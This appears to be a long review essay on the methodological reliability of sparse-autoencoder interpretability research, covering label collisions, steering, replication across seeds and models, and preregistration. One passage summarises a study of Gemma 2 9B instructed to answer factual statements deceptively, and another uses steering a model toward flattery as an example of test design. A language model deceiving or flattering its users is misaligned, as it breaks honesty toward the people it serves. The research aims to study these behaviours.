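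Ma and colleagues also offer a theory of why SAEs might favour verbal cues. In a common version of SAE training, the penalty grows with the size of each entry in the feature list. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the best list is found by shrinking every entry by a fixed amount and setting the small ones to zero. Suppose a reasoning activation has a cue of size 1 in one direction, plus variation of total size 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, so each of those entries is typically about 0.1. If the penalty shrinks every entry by 0.3, the cue is reduced to 0.7, but nearly all the other entries become zero, leaving about 0.04% of the variation (measured by squared size). The SAE would then keep a cue such as the word "wait" and lose nearly all the variation in how a solution reconsiders a step. The calculation assumes an idealized dictionary, so it shows how the problem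 could arise but doesn't establish that this explains the results.

### One label for a hundred features

Even an accurate label may not single out a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features that human experts had labeled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, spread over 18 layers of the two models. According to notes beside some of these labels, one feature fires in algebra, another fires in scientific writing, and others predict particular words such as "are".

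McCann also measures how much a label narrows the search. Picking one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the average label supplies 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

The 82.1% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of features. Many of the labels concern nouns, verbs and whether they are singular or plural, so the experts were describing many closely related features. But searching an atlas for "plural nouns" also returns a list of closely related features. A claim that the model "uses a plural-noun feature" doesn't specify which one, so two teams could report the same finding about different features.

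The usual scoring test can't detect this problem, because the label "plural nouns" can score well for every feature that fires on plural nouns. McCann proposes a harder test, which pairs each feature with its neighbours, the features that fire on similar text. A judge model is given one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and must use the label to identify which passage belongs to the first feature. A label that fits both equally well would score about 50%. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as the usual test, which is a lot for a whole atlas but practical for the one feature that a paper is about.

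### Why discovery scores don't predict the effect of an edit

Researchers usually pick features by how they behave on ordinary prompts and then use them for steering or ablation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features in the Gemma 2 models on input (how well a feature's activations match a set of associated words) and on output (how well those words match the feature's effect on what the model writes). Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with only high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best.

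Guo and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond particular scores. For example, if two features always fire together with equal strength and the output depends only on the second, the first feature correlates perfectly with the output, yet removing it has no effect. Using more prompts doesn't help, because the two features fire equally on every prompt.

The general argument compares two possible models. Let h be the activation on any prompt, and F(h) the first model's output. Take one observed activation, h₁, and a direction v (of length 1) along which none of the observed activations differ. The second model's output is

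F(h) + c × v·(h − h₁)

On every observed prompt the added term is zero, so the two models give the same outputs, and every correlation, difference in means or probe result is the same for both. But if a researcher steers by a distance α along v, the two outputs change by amounts that differ by αc, and c can be any number. The observations therefore don't determine the size or sign of steering's effect.

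This is a worst case, and it depends on which directions the prompts don't cover. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can differ along at most 10 directions out of thousands. A more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, but it still couldn't separate features that always fire together.

Researchers who have the model's weights can compute the gradient instead of inferring the effect from correlations. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every activation. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

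Guo and colleagues open with an example from Gemma 2 9B. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction had selected 39 features for the task. Removing the first-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though this altered the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. Predictions from the gradient were close to both results. They chose this example after seeing their results, using a rule that only this case satisfied, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

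In a broader comparison, Guo and colleagues removed single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. The gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of these cases, depending on the model, and the probes in 17% to 35%. Random guessing would get about half right, but the probes scored lower because they often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. They used only the last token of the prompt, while many of the selected features were active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all the tokens missed far fewer of these effects but still overestimated the effects overall.

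Gradients also did better at choosing features. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues pushed each candidate feature by its highest observed activation and recorded which one moved the output most. The gradient had ranked that feature first in 16 of the 28, the statistical method in 3 and the probe in 1. At five times that push, the output no longer changed in proportion to the push, so the gradient's predictions were far off for most features, and researchers who steer that strongly still have to measure the effect directly.

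A gradient predicts what an edit will do, which is the third claim. Guo and colleagues point out that it is a broader question whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, or is the only mechanism behind it.

### Claims worded more strongly than their evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods can show. They used a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which they illustrate with refusals:

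- **Association:** do certain activations go together with refusing a request?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations make the model refuse more or less often?
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a given change have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Claims on the counterfactual rung are easier to test in a language model than in a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the change in place. The rerun shows the effect of one edit on one prompt. It doesn't show that the model normally decides in that way, so a rerun alone isn't enough to support the fourth claim about the "Wait" feature.

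The study took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rungs of each claim's method and wording, with some human checking. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than their method. Leaving out the cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that someone had found, reduced this to 47.0%. The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

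These percentages depend a lot on the rater. Seven language models rated all the claims again, using the same instructions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance, so the wording ratings fell short. The seven models rated between 34% and 66% of the claims as too strong, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% the second time, with a fixed prompt.

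Some of the disagreement may arise because words such as "encodes" have no settled meaning in the field. The rating instructions put "encodes" on the top rung because it can imply that the model relies on the information, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information out. A checklist in the same paper even lists "X encodes Y" as an association. The study therefore supports the cautious conclusion that readers could often take a claim to mean more than the evidence shows.

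The gap doesn't show that the underlying results are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as a sign that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The raters also recorded whether anyone had replicated each finding, but the paper reports no overall replication rate. The analysis code includes a test of whether strongly worded claims replicate less often, but Joshi and colleagues left it switched off. They describe one paper that claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups had independently replicated its findings.

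The fourth claim also depends on assumptions that an experiment may not test, so careful wording alone wouldn't be enough. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state these assumptions, as economists do when they claim to have found a cause. For a circuit, these assumptions include that the chosen parts account for every route to the behaviour, and that the intervention doesn't activate a route that is normally inactive. None of the ten well-known papers Lin and Liu checked had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its raters worked mainly from titles and abstracts, where one is unlikely to appear.

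### Do cheap interventions weed out false leads?

Some of these errors may not last, because interventions on a model are quick to run. If a feature does nothing, the next person to ablate it may find out. For Ma and colleagues, picking the candidates and injecting words took about an hour per combination on a single graphics processor.

Ablation is good at removing features that merely accompany a behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B while it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched that of a probe for whether a statement is true, and then by how strongly the gradient linked each one to the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, although chance would produce two or three.

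Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. The order was the same but the gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% for features on both lists and 8.5% for features only on the probe's list). Random features are a weak baseline because most features are inactive on any given token, and removing them changes nothing. Random features that were active on the same statements would be a fairer test.

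Even the features that passed this test may not represent truth. They may just make the model more likely to say "True". Across 800 statements, removing the set of 16 features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues see the consistent direction as a sign that the features carry the truth signal that the probe reads, but it fits both explanations equally well.

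Of the 186 claims that Joshi and colleagues examined, 150 rested on interventions. These included more than 60 of the 99 claims that were worded more strongly than their method supported. Typically, researchers had changed the output by editing a component and then described that component as the mechanism. A false claim can survive an intervention for several reasons.

Steering may push a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Ma and colleagues steered with three of their top features, adding twice the highest activation they had seen in the reasoning texts. On a test of difficult science questions, steering with one of the features lowered the model's accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. The questions have four options each, so guessing would give 25%. Changing this feature changes the output, but the push may have damaged the model. A smaller push, within the feature's normal range, would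 be more informative.

An edit can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an illusion of this kind from earlier work, and an example with two numbers can reproduce it. The first number, x, is 1 when the prompt is about sport and −1 otherwise, but no later part of the model uses it. The second, y, is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would change the output. A researcher takes a direction made of equal parts x and y, and copies the activation along it from a sport prompt, (1, 0), to another prompt, (−1, 0). The second prompt's activation becomes (0, 1). Because y is now 1, the output changes, and the researcher concludes that the model uses this direction to recognize sport, even though neither number influences the output in normal use.

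Some effects of removing a feature come from the SAE rather than the feature. If software replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, it also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activation. They also suggest running an edit that should change nothing and confirming that nothing changes.

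Researchers can also make the opposite error, dropping a true lead because ablating a feature had no effect, when in fact backup routes in the model compensated for the loss (the hydra effect). Removing several related features at once is a better test than removing each one separately.

Finally, when interventions take little compute, it is easy to run many and report the best. Suppose a researcher steers with 20 candidate features at five strengths each, and a push unrelated to flattery has a 3% chance of producing a convincingly flattering reply. If the 100 runs are independent, the chance of at least one such reply is 95% (1 − 0.97^100). To avoid this, the researcher can use the first round only to choose a feature and a strength, then test that pair on new prompts against random pushes of the same size. Someone who doesn't know which push produced each reply should judge the replies.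 If the random pushes are also fixed in advance, neither side of the comparison benefits from picking the best of many runs.

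## What counts as replicating a finding about a model

Suppose one team reports that a certain feature in an atlas makes a model flatter its users. Another team downloads the code, runs it on the same atlas and gets the same result. The match is almost guaranteed, because both teams used the same model, dictionary, prompts and labels, including any errors in them.

Rerunning code catches errors in programming and reporting. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks interpretability studies by rerunning them. In one study, written by another AI agent, the reported score for a circuit was 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three checks. In another, by human researchers, the published code contained an invalid file. A study without such errors can still report a false discovery.

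### What each change can expose

A replication tests a finding harder when it shares less with the original study.

| What changes | Errors this can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same code and atlas) | Bugs and misreported numbers | All of those below |
| Prompts | Luck or odd wording in the original prompts | Accidents of one dictionary |
| Dictionary, for the same model | Features that exist only because of one SAE training run | Accidents of one copy of the model |
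| Training seed of the model | Accidents of one model's training | Effects of a shared design and shared training text |
| Model family | Mechanisms peculiar to one design or training text | Flaws in a shared method |
| Team and method | The first team's choices and faults in its tools | A weak comparison that both teams consider reasonable |

A finding that survives a larger change, such as a move to another company's model, has stronger support, but a failure is harder to interpret. The cause could be the model, its dictionary, its labels or the new team's method. When a result disappears with new prompts on the same dictionary, only the prompts can be responsible.

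The easiest thing to change in a replication is the prompts, and new prompts were enough to drop GPT-2's "cryptographic keys" feature from first place. Even a real effect will usually look smaller the second time because of the winner's curse. The next step is to repeat the test with a second dictionary.

### Dictionaries trained with different seeds

SAE training starts from random values, which depend on a number called the seed. If a feature reflects something in the language model, an SAE trained with another seed should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using two SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same text in the same order.

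The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the features once by encoder direction, which determines when a feature fires, and once by decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

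By this rule, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for a much larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so shared features can still differ noticeably. But the match is far closer than chance would produce. Among 32,768 random directions in the first model's 768-dimensional space, the nearest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

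With nine seeds, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one dictionary. Some of these had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was unrelated. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

Later studies found anything from slightly less agreement to much more:

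- Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely.
- Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data but different seeds.
- Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data.

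| Study | Dictionaries compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Average decoder cosine of all pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | about 75% |
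| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 50 million against 500 million training tokens | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 29% |

An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their figure is a best case. Even so, 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their dictionaries probably agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose. One likely reason is dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. That is a concern for atlases with 262,144 features per dictionary.

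The studies differ on which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the best results from TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Two other groups, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found older SAEs with a sparsity penalty more stable, though in the GPT-2 study these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. All three groups found that features tend to recur more if they fire often. In the Pythia dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

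### What happens to the features that don't recur

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The labels of unstable features more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

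Together, unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differ, so they are not just noise. An experiment on artificial data shows how this can happen. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learned a different set. A researcher who finds an unstable feature may therefore have found a real region of the model's activations, and should describe the region rather than the single feature.

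Two good dictionaries can also disagree because several learned features can stand for the same true one. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had only 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones closely (an average cosine of 0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77.

Recurrence is still a useful test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but label scores could still be high. Heap and colleagues had already found the same about label scores in Pythia, so this result replicates theirs in a different model.

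Standard quality scores don't show whether features will recur. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored about as well on several tests as one trained on 500 million, yet only 29% of their features met the strict rule for a match. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. Agreement between independent runs may be even lower, because the runs in this study seem to have started from the same random values. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

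Users of a public atlas usually can't check any of this. Li (2026) reports in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that no public release includes a second training seed, and trained new SAEs to get one. Comparing layers within an atlas is no substitute for comparing seeds. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between layers may come from the shared seed.

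Attribution graphs also change with the seed. Li transferred graphs between dictionaries and found that much of a graph disappeared if each dictionary kept only the features it had selected for that token. The missing part lay on features just below the selection cut-off, so two graphs can look more different than the dictionaries used to build them.

A feature can also recur in every dictionary and be mislabeled each time. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning. If software labels an exclamation-mark feature "excessive praise" in one dictionary, it may do the same in the others. Song and colleagues found that closely matched features had similar labels, with an average rating of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the worst matches. But the same software wrote both labels in each pair, so a shared error would count as agreement.

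### Other training runs of the same model

All of these comparisons kept the language model fixed. If its developer trained it again with another seed, the new copy might do the same job with different parts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism, and proposes five ways in which they could correspond:

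| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job in both |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

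Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary. Matches on the other axes are additional evidence, and a claim can hold on one axis but fail on another.

Trott tested the scheme by looking for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each size, at 16 points in training. Such heads emerged in every model after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

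The growth curves for different seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, but any two curves that start low, climb and level off are strongly correlated, so the shared timing of the climb is better evidence. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention, not whether the models relied on them. Most models could also be expected to learn to attend to the previous token, because doing so is simple and useful, but the same may not be true of a mechanism for flattery.

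The scheme shows that claims in atlas research can't identify features by number if they are meant to apply to other models. "Feature 412 in layer 20 detects false claims" has no meaning in a newly trained copy, but researchers could test in that copy whether the middle layers contain a direction that separates true from false claims, and whether changing it changes the answer.

Developers rarely release other seeds or checkpoints (saved copies from earlier in training), so hardly anyone can run these tests. Trott agrees, and adds that existing models aren't a representative sample of possible models, because research and commercial interests determine which ones get built. The question is still just as important, and researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family. A study of position or relations between components doesn't need checkpoints. These options help with simple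 mechanisms, but less with behaviours that only appear in much larger models.

### Anthropic's feature claims on an open model

In 2024, Anthropic reported that SAEs find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that changing a feature can steer the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested both claims on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the 32 layers, and feature labels written by a language model. The model, the SAEs and the team all differed from those in Anthropic's study.

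The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was set to a steering strength of 2. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also matched their labels.

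Other tests exposed several weaknesses:

- Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.
- Small changes in strength had odd effects. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. Another coffee feature produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6.
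- Some labels were wrong. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".
- Context mattered in ways the labels didn't mention. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.
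- Similar labels didn't distinguish features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and the team wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more than the other four.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their results therefore show that these failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. The steering tests used one random seed and 70 tokens of output, so a switch from coffee to tea could partly be due to chance in the model's word choice. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would settle this and would take little compute.

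The failures also don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million features for a single layer, roughly a thousand times as many as Llama Scope's, and might have separate features for coffee and coffins. The steering strengths may not be comparable either. Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation. Ronge and colleagues describe multiplying the feature's current activation in one part of their paper and multiplying its direction in another, and these give different results whenever the feature is inactive. Anyone repeating their experiment would first have to establish which method they used.

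The weaknesses still matter for safety work, though, even if they are rare. Someone who suppresses a feature to prevent harmful output needs to know that the feature does what its label describes, and these examples show that the label alone is not enough evidence.

### A result about rhyme that only partly carried over

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" at the line break changed the ending, but doing this at other positions did not.

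*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public sets of transcoders in seven combinations. It splits the result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model represents the planned word there.

The first claim held in all seven combinations. But in six, the position was the last token before the rhyme word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. An intervention there can make the next word more likely even if the model has no plan. Random features also had their largest effects at the end of the prompt. Only two combinations had an effect large enough to change what the model wrote.

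The other two claims did not hold in these models. When Jacopin intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the added word usually appeared at the start of the line and the rhyme stayed the same. A final test, which used no transcoder, replaced every layer's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The ending switched to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

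That last test makes it unlikely that poor transcoders alone explain the failure. The models may be too small. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation, and cites a successful replication by Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges as models grow.

An earlier paper by Jacopin described the same single-position pattern as a replication of Anthropic's result. The pattern matched, but its position is equally consistent with the model choosing the rhyme at the last moment. In genetics, a replication has to involve the same variant. Researchers studying models similarly need to state before the test which parts of a finding must match.

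### When one model is enough

Some researchers study a model because many people use it, not as a sample of models in general. They may reasonably ask why a finding about Claude should have to hold in Pythia. Trott accepts that findings don't need to generalize when a study is about one particular model, but argues that the field mostly aims to make general claims.

Some published claims are about one model, and others are about models in general. "Claude 3.5 Haiku chose this rhyme before writing the line" is about one model, as is the Qwen team's claim that a Chinese-language feature caused a particular faulty reply. "Language models plan ahead" and "SAEs produce interpretable features for large models" are general. The evidence for general claims is often narrow. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single checkpoint.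 There is also no good estimate of how often such findings replicate, since Joshi and colleagues' review of 186 claims gave no overall rate.

Replicating a claim about one model requires testing it on new prompts, but not on other models. If the claim is about the model rather than its dictionary, replication also requires a second dictionary or a method that uses none. Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the rhyme result from end to end, because both the model and its transcoder are proprietary.

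Such claims also stop applying when the developer replaces the model. Researchers could automate the analysis and repeat it for every release, but Trott replies that they would still need a theory to describe how the models resemble one another. For a safety check on a deployed model, repeating the analysis is better than relying on a resemblance to an older one. But the people running the check still need to know that their method gives correct answers, which they can learn only by trying it on other models, including some whose mechanisms they already know.

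## Preregistration and held-out tests when the data are already public

In preregistration, researchers publish a dated statement of their hypothesis, method and analysis before they see the data, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Medical researchers adopted the practice first. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists followed in the 2010s, after many well-known results failed to replicate.

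With a plan on record, researchers can't quietly try several analyses and keep the one that worked, or drop an outcome that disappointed them. They also can't present a pattern they noticed in the data as a prediction, which is called HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). For example, someone who finds a feature labeled "excessive praise" in a top-twenty list and then writes as if theory had pointed to it is HARKing. But a plan doesn't fix a bad comparison, so a preregistered test can still confirm a feature that only tracks conversation length.

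### When the data came first

Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, complained that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see the data, and that tuning the analysis to the data invalidates the usual tests. Thompson and colleagues point out that under this strict definition of confirmatory research, work on open data can be confirmatory only if researchers register their plans before the data are released.

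Weston, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) take a looser view in *Recommendations for Increasing the Transparency of Analysis of Preexisting Data Sets*. They think researchers can test a theory on existing data if they register the analysis before running it and declare what they already know about the data. Such knowledge can come from reading alone. For example, psychologists who study personality and health often read papers based on one large American survey of older people, and they learn that extraversion and conscientiousness are highly correlated in it. They may then adjust for conscientiousness in their own analysis of extraversion, and readers can't tell that the data suggested the adjustment.

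Researchers can't prove that they haven't already looked at a public dataset. Weston and colleagues accept this, but reply that preregistration always rests on trust, since people can register a study they have already finished, or file several plans and cite the one that worked. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*. They agree that a late plan still limits what a researcher can do, but warn that it can give a claim undeserved credibility.

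Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an atlas, because researchers can generate new data at any time by running the language model on new prompts. The strict definition rules out confirmatory work on stored activations, which everyone can already see, but allows it on activations that don't exist yet. A researcher who has spent a year browsing a dictionary can therefore still name a feature, register a prediction and test it on prompts that nobody has run.

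### Do preregistered studies report fewer positive results?

If preregistration prevents false positives, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared published psychology studies with and without preregistration. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered studies with similar studies that had no registered plan. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) made the comparison in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, as the earlier *Registered reports* had.

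Some of these samples include registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results.

| Field and sample | Form of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
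| Psychology, van den Akker and colleagues | Registry only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Parapsychology, *Registered reports* | Registered reports | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology, Wiseman and Watt | Registry that reviews plans | 16% | 46.6% |

The most careful comparison in psychology found no significant difference between preregistered and other studies in how often they report null results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) mistakenly cites it as evidence that preregistration leads to more null results. The largest gap comes from registered reports, but these also remove a journal's reason to prefer positive results, so preregistration can't explain all of the gap. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

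If psychic abilities don't exist, parapsychology works rather like a null model for research practice, and about 5% of its hypotheses should succeed at a threshold of 0.05. The 8.4% from registered reports is compatible with that rate (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%). The 16% from the registry is too high (9.4% to 24.7%), so some other problem probably remained. Wiseman and Watt mention poor randomisation and "sensory leakage", in which a participant picks up the answer by ordinary means. Unreported failures could also be responsible, because only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

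Evidence from medicine on the effects of registration is mixed. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that 17 of 30 large heart trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, and that null results later became more common. Registration became compulsory over that period, but trials also changed in other ways. Wiseman and Watt cite another comparison in which registered and unregistered trials had similar outcomes.

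The effect of preregistration seems to depend on how detailed the plan is and whether anyone checks it. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found that registrations in economics often contained no analysis plan, or one too vague to constrain anyone. The working-paper version by Brodeur and Cook covers 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

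Researchers tend to depart from their plans when no one checks. Baldwin and colleagues cite a review of 67 trials in leading medical journals, which on average reported 58% of the outcomes they had specified and added about five new ones without disclosing the change. In a review of 23 preregistered psychology papers, all 23 departed from their plans and only one disclosed it. The parapsychology registry is unusual because its administrators review every confirmatory plan, ask for changes to almost all of them, and don't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing starts.

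### A template for experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro's paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concerns experiments that treat language models as participants, for example in economic games. It lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, in seven groups from the choice of model to the final report. Some of these, such as dropping outliers, are familiar from psychology, while others are new, such as retrying a prompt when the model refuses or allowing the model more thinking tokens in one condition.

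To show how much a researcher's choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. The test had 2,430 versions: nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where human studies typically give 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that spread must be real, since models may differ in how strongly they anchor and extreme anchors may work differently from mild ones. Even so, a researcher could report three models that agree and leave out six that don't.

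The template has fields for the exact model version, the sampling settings and the full text of every prompt. Researchers state the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for a positive result. They also say how they will treat refusals, and if a language model scores the replies, they give its version and instructions. If they plan to check several models or wordings, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. A plan can have stages if it states the rule for moving between them, such as switching to harder items when pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

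The template's most useful field for atlas research is the history of pilot work. It is fine for a researcher to try fifteen prompts before choosing one, but readers need to know about the other fourteen. The template has no fields for a dictionary, a feature or a null model, so interpretability researchers would have to add them. Vaccaro reports no studies that have used the template so far.

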